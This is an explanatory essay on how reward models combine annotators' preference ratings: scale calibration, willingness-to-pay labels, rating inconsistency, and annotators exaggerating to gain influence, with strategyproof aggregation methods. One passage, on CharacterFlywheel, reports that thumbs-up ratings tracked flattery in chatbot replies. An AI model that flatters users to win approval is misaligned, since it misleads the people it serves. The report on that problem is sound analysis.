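If "typical" means the root mean square, which is the standard deviation when a person's gaps average zero, everyone's corrected gaps have an average square of 1. Someone whose gaps are all the same size gets a corrected gap of 1 on every pair. Someone with nine gaps of 5 points for every gap of 100 gets 3.1 on the pair they rated 100 points apart and 0.16 on each of the others. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives all annotators the same average squared gap, but they can still concentrate their influence on a few pairs.

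Other corrections keep less of the information in the original numbers. *ReasonEdit* (2026), a paper on judgments of edited images, replaces each rating with its percentile among that annotator's own ratings before averaging. The Borda count transforms utilities in much the same way. *ResponseRank* uses only the order of each person's preference strengths.

Some correction is unavoidable when annotators use different scales. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), annotators chose their own scales for rating simulated robots. On one task they used 6.22 levels on average, with a standard deviation of 2.30. The paper warns against comparing their raw ratings without normalizing them or making further assumptions.

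### A separate line for each annotator

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates how each person uses the scale after training the reward model. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method assumes that annotator j's ratings follow a straight line:

rating = α_j · reward + β_j + error.

The slope α_j is the number of rating points the annotator adds for each extra unit of reward. The offset β_j is the rating they would give a response with a reward of zero. The procedure has four steps:

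1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences. Raj used pairs of preferred and less preferred responses from PRISM.
2. Fit a line to each annotator's ratings by least squares. Raj did this for 1,394 people with at least six ratings each.
3. Estimate how much the true slopes vary between people. The fitted slopes vary more than the true ones because each contains sampling error, so Raj subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the fitted slopes. The result is τ².
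4. Move each fitted slope toward the population mean, and do the same for the offsets.

The last step uses the formula

shrunk slope = ω_j · (fitted slope) + (1 − ω_j) · (mean slope), with ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j).

Here V_j is the sampling variance of annotator j's fitted slope, which falls as the annotator rates more responses. On PRISM, Raj estimated τ² at about 26 for slopes and 116 for offsets, with a residual standard deviation of 23.5 points. If the rewards of the responses a person rated have a variance of 1, their fitted slope gets a weight of 0.22 after 6 ratings and 0.87 after 144, the fewest and most ratings by any annotator in the data. If the mean slope is 10 and Chris's fitted slope is 20, the method would use a slope of 12.2 for Chris after 6 ratings and 18.7 after 144.

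Raj tested the lines on ratings that the fitting step hadn't used.

| Prediction method | Root mean squared error (rating points) |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, shrunk toward the mean | 23.33 |

The shrunk lines reduced the error by 8.58% compared with one line for everyone. Shrinkage helps because a line fitted to a few ratings follows their noise. The reduction was 5.88% when Raj predicted ratings from conversations not used to fit the lines. Predictions got worse for 28.1% of people. The method did worse than the single line with about three ratings per person and needed five to do better. Raj warns that people with few ratings get the most shrinkage, which could hide the habits of underrepresented groups.

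Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from accounting for how generously or harshly each annotator rates. As with HelpSteer2's paired ratings, these differences don't give any annotator extra weight on a pair.

Annotators' slopes have a standard deviation of about 5 rating points per unit of reward, even though including them brings only a small gain. If one response's reward is 2 higher than the other's, two annotators whose slopes are one standard deviation above and below the mean have expected rating gaps that differ by about 20 points. That difference is four times Ana's entire preference, but it is small compared with the noise in individual ratings, which accounts for most of the prediction error.

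An annotator's slope also depends on how much they agree with the shared reward model. Suppose Chris uses the whole slider but likes short answers, while the reward model scores long ones higher. His ratings won't rise with the reward, so his fitted slope could be close to zero, just like that of someone who barely moves the slider. Raj finds that differences in values, rather than noise in people's ratings, account for most of the variation in slopes on PRISM. A developer who sees a low slope could therefore mistake an annotator who disagrees with the reward model for one who uses little of the scale.

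Demographic data wouldn't help much. Raj compared the slopes and offsets with age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After correction for multiple tests, the only remaining link was between gender and offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

The method worked about as well on PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, but it barely helped with MultiPref's ordinal preference labels. A formula that had predicted the gains on four other datasets to within 0.2 percentage points predicted a 17.96% reduction for MultiPref, but the actual reduction was 0.47%. Raj's explanation is that both the formula and the method assume bell-shaped variation, which a handful of ordered answers doesn't have. Corrections for sliders may therefore not work for the strength labels in earlier sections.

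### Correcting predictions without changing the reward

A line with a positive slope never changes the order of two responses. Raj proves that the correction therefore can't affect which response the model predicts an annotator will prefer. Accuracy on the pairs used to test the method was 68.34% both before and after. (One person's shrunk slope was slightly negative, but this didn't change the result.)

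The shared reward also stays the same, so anyone who influenced it heavily during training keeps that influence. In Raj's experiment, wide ratings gave no one an advantage because the reward model learned from pairs, so Chris's 100-point gap and Ana's 5-point gap would each have counted as one choice. If the model had learned from the ratings with squared error, Chris would have had 20 times Ana's influence when the rewards were equal, and fitting lines afterward wouldn't undo that.

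Raj also tried a procedure that does change the training data. It relabels preference pairs using the corrected rewards, then trains a new language model on them with DPO. On pairs from people who were not in the training data, accuracy rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B in a single run, and by an average of 12.90 points for Mistral-7B over seven runs.

Relabeling can change who shapes the model without necessarily making their influence more equal. Suppose each pair gets a new label from its own annotator's line. Since a positive slope preserves the order, the new label always favors the response that the shared model already scored higher. If the annotator had preferred the other response, relabeling would flip their vote, as Wang and colleagues did with suspect pairs in some of their experiments with margins. The data would become more consistent and easier to learn from, partly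 because relabeling had removed the dissent. Average accuracy could rise even if people with unusual tastes were worse off.

### What would you pay for the better response?

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked annotators to choose the better of two responses and give the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. For their dataset, CardinalPrefs, they hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who made over 25,000 such judgments on pairs from Anthropic's data and a public chatbot leaderboard. The labelers reported that adding an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone.

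The case for collecting amounts rests on a theorem. If the data record only which of two responses to the same prompt is better, no algorithm can pick the most preferred language model for every possible set of preferences and every set of available models.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second. Two developers agree on both judgments, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm picks the same model for both, and one developer gets the wrong model. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the developers agree on every comparison.

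For example, suppose two models are compared three times. The first wins once by correcting a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and the second wins twice with stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins more comparisons, but the first is far more valuable.

The theorem still allows some uses of choices. A developer could ask people to compare whole models, choose between gambles, or say which of two preferences is stronger, as Chittepu and colleagues propose. Inconsistent choices can also reveal how strong a preference is, as an earlier section showed, but Whitfill and Slocum doubt that this works well. Annotators could choose the corrected response nearly every time, whether the correction removes an obvious spelling error or a dangerous medical error, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

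If w is the amount a labeler would pay to get B instead of A, with a negative value if they prefer A, the loss is

(r_B − r_A − w)² = (d − w)².

The squared error (d − w)² has the derivative 2(d − w), so a labeler's pull is twice the distance between the model's gap, d, and the labeler's amount, w. If Ana and Ben would each pay $5 for B and Chris would pay $100 for A, the total error is smallest when d is −30, as with the slider. But the slider stops at 100, and if the amount is open-ended, a labeler's pull has no limit.

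### How well the amounts worked

To test the method directly, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could judge each model as a whole. They checked whether training put more weight on the model the labeler preferred. Training on amounts did so in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where amounts were right 44 times and choices 16 times. Both counted as right when the labeler was indifferent. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because they piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one with promising results.

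They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on CardinalPrefs with DPO and a version of it that uses the squared-error loss. Against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of comparisons and the one trained on choices won 3.8%. Both rates are low, and the paper gives no margin of error for the difference.

On held-out pairs, the two models favored the better response about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When each pair was weighted by the amount the labeler would pay, the model trained on amounts did better, at 56.7% against 52.8%. But it did worse on pairs where the better response won mainly on style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. A labeler who would pay a little for a better tone on many prompts can therefore lose influence to one who would pay a lot for a correct answer on a few.

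### Is a dollar a common unit?

Whitfill and Slocum argue that money has a meaningful scale because $5 is worth five times as much as $1. They assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person, however much they already have. The assumption is reasonable for small amounts and makes one person's answers comparable across prompts, but it doesn't make Ana's dollars comparable with Chris's.

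Suppose Ana and Ben each earn $20,000 a year and would pay $5 for B, while Chris earns $400,000 and would pay $100 for A. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, each of them would get the same benefit from their preferred option. Adding the dollars would then favor A by $90, even though B's total benefit is twice A's. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of a college admissions chatbot, the low-income students who most need information about financial aid would also be the least able to pay for it.

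The labelers didn't pay anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments were not very different. Overstated amounts wouldn't change the winner on any pair if everyone overstated by the same factor, but they could if Chris tripled his amounts and Ana reported hers accurately. Some of the labels in CardinalPrefs aren't in money, because the researchers also tried asking labelers to value each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Each person's unit then depends on how much they value the reference.

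Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation to make them comparable. They justify this by proving that multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant leaves the preferred model unchanged. That holds for one person's rewards, but dividing Ana's amounts by 5 and Chris's by 100 uses two different constants, which can change the preferred model. The division also makes Chris's dollar count for less than Ana's. This would remove the effect of Chris's higher income, but also the effect of Chris caring more about most prompts, if he did. The correction would be needed only if dollars weren't already a common unit between people.

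Whitfill and Slocum say they want to learn the developer's preference, so they aren't trying to treat different people fairly and don't face the problem of combining several people's preferences. Given that goal, putting the five labelers' answers on one scale makes more sense, because it is like calibrating five thermometers that measure the same temperature. Under this interpretation, disagreement between labelers is measurement error, and there was plenty of it. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set of pairs. Labelers earned bonuses for agreement, which fits the goal of measuring one preference but would discourage people from reporting unusual tastes.

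Each training pair had an answer from only one labeler, so nobody outweighed anyone else on the same pair. Any difference in influence came from how each person's amounts affected the model's shared parameters. With only five labelers, one person's habits could affect thousands of pairs.

### Ratings that change from one occasion to the next

All of these corrections assume that a person's numbers reflect a fairly stable preference. Evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms in *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they sometimes don't. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A change of opinion seems unlikely to explain that. Another participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive,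 so the participant may have read it differently each time.

These examples come from 44 cases that the researchers selected because identical content had received ratings at least 15 points apart. They show that large changes happen, but not how often. Of all 683 pairs of similar content rated by the same PRISM participant, about 20% had ratings at least 15 points apart.

The wording of a prompt can also affect an annotator's rating. One PluriHarms annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. Among prompts the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

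Even in a single sitting, people's answers to different kinds of questions don't match perfectly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rank four models and then rate them from 0 to 100. The highest-rated model was also the highest-ranked one 68.8% of the time. Participants also said how much they would hypothetically pay per week for each model, up to $10. The top model by amount matched the top model by rating 72.3% of the time. An annotator's weight can therefore depend partly on which question the developer asks.

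Instability in ratings is most likely to reverse small preferences. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, 15 points is about one standard deviation of the change between a person's ratings of similar content. If the gap between Ana's ratings of two responses had the same standard deviation, her 5-point preference for B would appear as a preference for A about 37% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. The true figure is probably lower when someone rates the responses side by side. Chris's 100-point preference would almost never reverse. This greater reliability is a reason to give large gaps more weight, as it was for the strong grades in the previous section.

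But raw ratings also give more weight to people who rate erratically. Someone who placed the slider at random would report an average gap of 33 points, so at equal rewards their average pull would be almost seven times Ana's. Dividing by the standard deviation would reduce their influence to roughly everyone else's level, which is still too much for random answers. A single changed rating can also decide a pair. If Chris had rated B at 90 instead of 0, a change as large as the one from 10 to 100 for the greeting, A's 30-point lead would have disappeared.

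Removing inconsistent annotators changes whose views the data represent. In PluriHarms, removing them reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is linked to more permissive judgments. Part of the link may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't give two ratings 15 points apart. A consistency filter would keep that person and could remove someone who uses the middle of the scale to make finer distinctions.

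## What an annotator can gain by exaggerating

So far, Chris has rated honestly. When he rated A at 4 and B at 0, he strongly preferred A. But someone with a mild preference could give the same ratings to get more influence, and the loss would give both people's ratings the same weight.

### Honest and strategic extremes

An annotator may give an extreme answer because they feel strongly, because they tend to use the ends of the scale, or without having an opinion at all. Ghafouri and colleagues point to sixty years of research in which people answered questions without holding a genuine view. An annotator exaggerates strategically only if they know their answer overstates their preference and give it anyway to change the result.

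To exaggerate strategically, annotators must care what the reward model learns and know roughly how the developer uses their answers. Whether they also need to know how others will rate depends on their goal. An annotator who wants response A to lead by as much as possible can give the strongest answer every time. An annotator who wants A's score to match his own opinion has to guess the other ratings, because too much exaggeration could push the score past his target.

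### Chris's best answer under each loss

Suppose Chris prefers A only slightly, while Ana and Ben still slightly prefer B. The table shows the fitted d when Chris answers honestly and when he gives the strongest answer the format allows. In both cases, Ana and Ben answer honestly and nobody cleans the data.

| Method | d, honest answer | d, strongest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.69 | 0.69 |
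| Llama 2's large margins | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Soft labels (0.6 for slight, 1 for strong) | 0.13 | −0.41 |
| Learned thresholds (0.5, 1.5 and 2.5) | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| Scaled loss (grades 1 to 3) | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3's filter | no answers left | falls without limit |
| Mean of 0-to-4 ratings | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Mean of 0-to-100 ratings | 1.67 | −30 |
| Median of 0-to-4 ratings | 1 | 1 |

In this example, exaggerating gains Chris nothing under a forced choice or a median. Among the other methods, it helps him least under margins. Even switching from "negligibly better", which has a margin of 0, to the strongest label only lowers d from 1.40 to 1.03, and no larger margin could bring it below 1. Whether he votes at all matters far more, because d would rise without limit on this pair if only Ana and Ben voted.

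People in the majority can gain more from a strong margin. If Chris uses the strongest label and Ana alone switches from "slightly" to "significantly", d rises from 1.03 to 2.02. B was already ahead, so the increase matters to Ana only if later training uses the size of the lead, as PPO does.

Under the scaled loss, a grade of 3 counts as three votes, so Chris can make A win by exaggerating. NVIDIA's cleaning would prevent this particular gain, because any vote for A from Chris, weak or strong, would remove the pair.

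Under the ranking method in *ResponseRank*, Chris can't gain emphasis by calling every preference clear. He could, however, call a preference clear when he expects others to disagree and slight when he expects them to agree, which would put more emphasis on the preferences where it might change the result.

Most of these gains disappear if everyone exaggerates. If Ana and Ben also choose the strongest grade, the scaled loss gives d = 0.69, the same as a forced choice. If all three use the ends of the 0-to-4 scale, B leads by 1.33. Such widespread exaggeration hurts an honest annotator with strong preferences, because other people's mild preferences look just as strong.

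In voting theory, *Overstating* shows that strategic voters in large elections with several candidates exaggerate their preferences when the ballot lets them express intensity. Different voting rules therefore have the same equilibria, which are sets of votes where nobody gains by changing their own. *Preference Intensity Representation* shows that two rules that add up points are equivalent for strategic voters in large elections if they share the same extremal ballots, which are ballots that don't amount to abstaining and that no mixture of other ballots could replace. Adding intermediate grades therefore makes no difference to these voters. These results don't carry over to small electorates, such as the three to five people who usually judge a pair in NVIDIA's data.

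### Why averages reward exaggeration

Francis Galton, who reported the ox-weighing contest mentioned earlier, distrusted averages for this reason and preferred the median. Karl Pearson recounts in *Statistical Investigations* that Galton thought an average gives voting power to "cranks" in proportion to their crankiness.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, work out the best strategy under an average. Each voter names a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is the weighted average. Voter i has an ideal outcome b_i and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. If w_i is the voter's weight and S is what everyone else's votes add to the average, the best vote is

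(b_i − S) / w_i,

or the nearest end of the scale if this falls outside it.

The formula also works on a 0-to-4 scale. Suppose Chris thinks A deserves a 3 and B a 2, and wants the fitted scores to match his own. Ana and Ben each give A a 2, which adds 4/3 to the average, so his best rating for A is (3 − 4/3) / (1/3) = 5. The scale stops at 4, so he gives a 4. Ana and Ben each give B a 3, which adds 2, so his best rating for B is 0. These are the same ratings he gave honestly in the HelpSteer example.

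Ana and Ben can respond in the same way:

| Who votes strategically | Score of A | Score of B | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Chris | 2.67 | 2.00 | −0.67 |
| All three | 2.00 | 2.67 | 0.67 |

In the last row, Ana and Ben raise their ratings for B to 4 and can lower their ratings for A to 1, which brings A's average back to the 2 they think it deserves. Chris exaggerates as before but ends up worse off than if everyone had been honest.

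Annotators with less weight in the average have more reason to give ratings at the ends of the scale. If Chris wanted B's average to be 2.5, his best rating in this group of three would be 1.5. If he were one of 100 annotators and the other 99 rated B at 3, his best rating would be 0, because even that would only lower the average to 2.97.

Renault and Trannoy see such behavior in a French training tax, where firms choose which schools receive their money. Firms, especially small ones, typically fund one school even though they could divide the money among several. Strategy may not be the only reason, since paying one school is also simpler.

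### The median on a single scale

Chris couldn't gain this way if the developer used the median rating, the result of minimizing absolute error. His honest 3 for A is already above the median of 2, so raising it to 4 changes nothing. In general, an annotator can change the median only by giving a rating on the other side of it, which can only move it further from their own opinion. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) makes the same point about Galton's contest, where no participant could have moved the median in the direction they wanted by misreporting their estimate.

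The economist Hervé Moulin characterized all such rules in 1980. As Renault and Trannoy present the theorem, preferences must be single-peaked, meaning that each person has one ideal point on a line and likes outcomes less as they move away from it in either direction. The theorem covers rules that use only people's reported ideal points, treat everyone alike, and never choose an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for no one. If no one can gain by lying under such a rule, it must choose the median of n people's reports and n − 1 fixed numbers.

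The fixed numbers work like extra ballots that the developer fills in beforehand. If half are at each end of the scale, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median. If they are evenly spaced, the rule gives the same result as strategic voting under an equally weighted average, but annotators can report honestly. For three annotators on a 0-to-4 scale, the fixed numbers would be 1.33 and 2.67. Adding these to the honest ratings gives a median of 2 for A and 2.67 for B, as in the last row of the table above.

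This protection holds only if each annotator wants the median to be a particular score. Suppose B's score minus A's is 1 for Ana, −3 for Ben and −1 for Chris, so the median is −1. If Chris wants A to lead by as much as possible, he can report −4 and move the median to −3. Exaggerating still can't change which response wins, because the sign of the median depends only on how many annotators prefer each response.

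Medians are also harder to use when there are more than two responses. Suppose three people rate responses X, Y and Z. The first gives them 3, 2 and 1, the second 1, 3 and 2, and the third 2, 1 and 3. The median gap puts X one point above Y and Y one point above Z, but it also puts Z one point above X. No set of rewards can fit all three gaps. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* proves more generally that, when the questions are connected closely enough, no rule that accepts every possible set of opinions can simultaneously rule out manipulation, give consistent answers, and treat both people and options equally.

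The median also doesn't depend on how far away the other opinions are, so it can be a poor estimate of the average. If the average opinion is 50 on a 0-to-100 scale, strategic averaging in a large population gives a result between about 29 and 71, according to Renault and Trannoy's bounds, while the median could be anywhere from 0 to 100. A developer who wants the average opinion might therefore get closer by averaging exaggerated ratings than by taking the median of honest ones. When the average opinion is near either end of the scale, neither method is clearly better.

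*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) compared the mean with a version of the median, adjusted so that the shares added up to the budget, in a laboratory. Groups of five divided a budget among three projects, and each participant had an assigned ideal division. Under the mean, people voted for extremes when they could easily see that this was their best strategy, and less often when they couldn't. More people voted truthfully under the adjusted median, but many still didn't, even when they had nothing to gain by lying. In some groups, one person could have gained by misreporting under this median, but nobody managed the difficult calculation this required. The median also gave participants higher total welfare on average.

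### Manipulating a choice between two responses

People can misreport which response they prefer even in a forced choice, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can reward this. In their three-response example from earlier, six of the ten people love X, but Y has 13 Borda points to X's 12. If two of those six claim to prefer Z to Y, Y drops to 11 points and X wins. Their utility rises from 3 to 10, although they answered every comparison involving X honestly.

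*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore treats data collection as a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that still work when participants act in their own interest.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, model a deployed system that chooses between two options at random, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and faces the same mix of pairs as in training. They find that labelers gain nothing by lying in this case. If labelers always choose the option they prefer, everyone gets the same expected welfare as if the system picked a random labeler for each pair and followed that person's choice. A false vote then only makes the labeler's less preferred option more likely. In the Borda example, however, the developer always uses the response with the highest reward, so a lie about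 Y and Z can decide whether X wins.

The guarantee also fails if people are more consistent when they care more. Labelers can then gain by choosing as if they cared more than they do. In the earlier population, where people like Ana and Ben picked B 60% of the time and people like Chris picked A 95% of the time, d was −0.34. If everyone like Ana and Ben always picked B, d would be 0.77. Calling this lying would be strange, since they would always be picking the response they prefer. Reading the responses carefully could have the same effect.

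Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following random labelers can, in the worst case, achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. This can happen, for instance, when a few people care intensely and most have a slight preference the other way. The loss was limited in their four datasets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses.

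### One labeler against the rest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), studies labelers who want to steer a language model toward their own preferences. Each labeler receives a fixed list of response pairs and picks one response from each pair, without marking how strongly they prefer it. A labeler's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A strategic labeler chooses as if their weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain on average by doing this, whatever the other labelers report.

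Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods fail this test: Pessimistic Social Welfare, which is designed to maximize average utility, and MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to maximize the utility of the worst-off person. To see how the first method fails, suppose Chris cares only about brevity and Ana only about warmth. One response scores 0.5 on both features, and another scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The balanced response has the higher total utility, at 1 against 0.75. But if Chris chooses as if he disliked warmth as much as he likes brevity, the reported total falls to 0.5 for the balanced response and stays at 0.75 for the brief one, so the brief one wins. Chris's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ana's falls from 0.5 to 0.

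Their most extreme example uses a feature that nobody cares about. Here is a version with three labelers, in which Ana and Ben want accuracy and Chris wants humor:

| Feature | Amount in A | Amount in B | Ana's and Ben's weight (each) | Chris's true weight | Weight Chris reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 9.999 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Humor | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Emoji | 9.9995 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

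With honest answers, B has a total utility of about 10 and A has 0.1. Chris can't raise A's estimated utility much by overstating his interest in humor, because the method limits the size of each labeler's weights and A contains very little humor. But A is full of emoji, so if he consistently picks responses with emoji, the method estimates his utility for A at 9.9995, slightly more than Ana and Ben's combined 9.999 for B. A then wins, and Chris gains 0.1 while Ana and Ben lose about 5 each.

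So a single labeler can do enormous damage for almost no personal benefit, using only binary choices. The example depends on two responses that differ greatly in an irrelevant feature, and on Chris knowing that this feature will favor A. Both methods estimate each labeler's preferences separately, so the proofs don't directly cover pooled training. The Borda example shows that labelers can manipulate pooled training too.

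### The cost of preventing manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of labelers. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that any rule that can choose among at least three outcomes without using chance either can be manipulated or always follows one fixed person. Suppose that person's favorite response is worthless to everyone else, while another response is almost as good for that person and ideal for the rest. Following the fixed person then gives a total utility of 1 when nearly k was possible.

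To get around this limit, they assume that a language model can vary each feature independently of the others. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, treats each feature as a separate vote:

1. Fit feature weights to each labeler's choices. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make those choices most probable.)
2. Find the range of weights that would also be reasonably consistent with each labeler's choices.
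3. Take the median weight across labelers for each feature, using every combination of weights in those ranges.
4. Choose the language model that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

In the emoji example, the median weight on emoji is 0 whatever Chris reports, since Ana and Ben both have a weight of 0.

The method has to estimate labelers' reported weights from their choices, and an estimation error can change a median's sign. Labelers can therefore gain by lying, but only up to a limit. They would have no reason to lie if the method had their exact reported weights. With n comparisons per labeler and p features, the limit is roughly proportional to √(p/n), so collecting four times as many comparisons roughly halves it. The limit also depends on how well each labeler's comparisons cover the things a language model might do.

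The bound on lost average utility has two parts, which grow like √(p/k) and k√(p/n), where p is the number of features, k is the number of labelers, and n is the number of comparisons each labeler answers. Adding labelers shrinks the first part but increases the second unless each labeler also answers many more comparisons. Ignoring constants, with one feature and the 40 labelers of InstructGPT, the second part would fall to 0.1 only after 160,000 comparisons per labeler. This is an upper bound, so the actual loss could be much smaller, but Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs and no experiments.

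The first part of the bound also assumes that the median approaches the mean as the number of labelers grows. That is reasonable if labelers' weights are spread symmetrically, but not if a minority cares much more than everyone else. Suppose 80% of labelers have a weight of −0.1 on some feature and 20% have a weight of 1. The mean is 0.12 and the median is −0.1, however many labelers take part. The method would reduce a feature that adds to total utility. It prevents a minority from gaining influence by exaggerating how much it cares, but it does so by ignoring the strength of the minority's preferences even when they are sincere.

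Accuracy can suffer too. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform that combines workers' probability estimates over many rounds. Under a scheme called Hedge, which lowers a worker's weight as their squared errors accumulate, someone with a strong preference can gain more weight by exaggerating it. Taking the median removes that incentive but doesn't give more weight to the most accurate worker. In the worst case, its total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if one worker is always right.

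### Would annotators do this?

Most annotators probably have little reason to exaggerate. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes, preference labels generally come from paid annotators in managed production systems. They follow guidelines, rarely find out how their answers changed a model, and may lose work if they disagree with others too often. Someone paid by the task may be more tempted to answer carelessly than to exaggerate. Accordingly, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model annotators' effort as well as their truthfulness.

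Checking for agreement makes large exaggerations risky, but it may still allow smaller ones, such as the 1 for B that would have kept Chris's ratings in HelpSteer2's data. He could choose such a rating on purpose only if he knew the 2-point limit and roughly how Ana and Ben would rate the responses, which a paid annotator usually doesn't know. When a pair has only one annotator, there is no other answer to check theirs against or to outvote it. One person still has little influence over a large dataset as a whole, but could have more on an unusual topic that few others label.

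People who give public feedback have more of a motive to exaggerate, because they may use the chatbot themselves or want it to support their political views or recommend their company's products. They don't have to follow annotation guidelines, and they could coordinate or open several accounts.

Developers can give this feedback less influence. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), users compare responses from two models, one known to be better, and the method gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's responses. This should help identify careless users. But a manipulator could keep their influence by answering ordinary questions honestly and lying about only one topic, and the method might give less weight to an honest user with unusual tastes.

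*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, reports that models trained to predict users' thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common, and often didn't give one to useful clarifying questions. The team therefore used the predictions only as additional scores when ranking candidate responses. This also limits what strategic users could achieve, though that wasn't the reason for the decision.

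No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure strategic exaggeration in the training of a deployed reward model. The proofs show when exaggerating would benefit an annotator, and the laboratory results show that people will exaggerate when they have a stake in the outcome and can easily see how, but neither measures how often annotators do it. A developer could investigate by randomly splitting annotators into two groups, telling one that the reward model will learn from the mean of their ratings and the other that it will learn from the median. If the first group gave more extreme ratings to the same responses, that would be evidence of strategy, because differences in feelings or rating habits wouldn't explain a gap between random groups.
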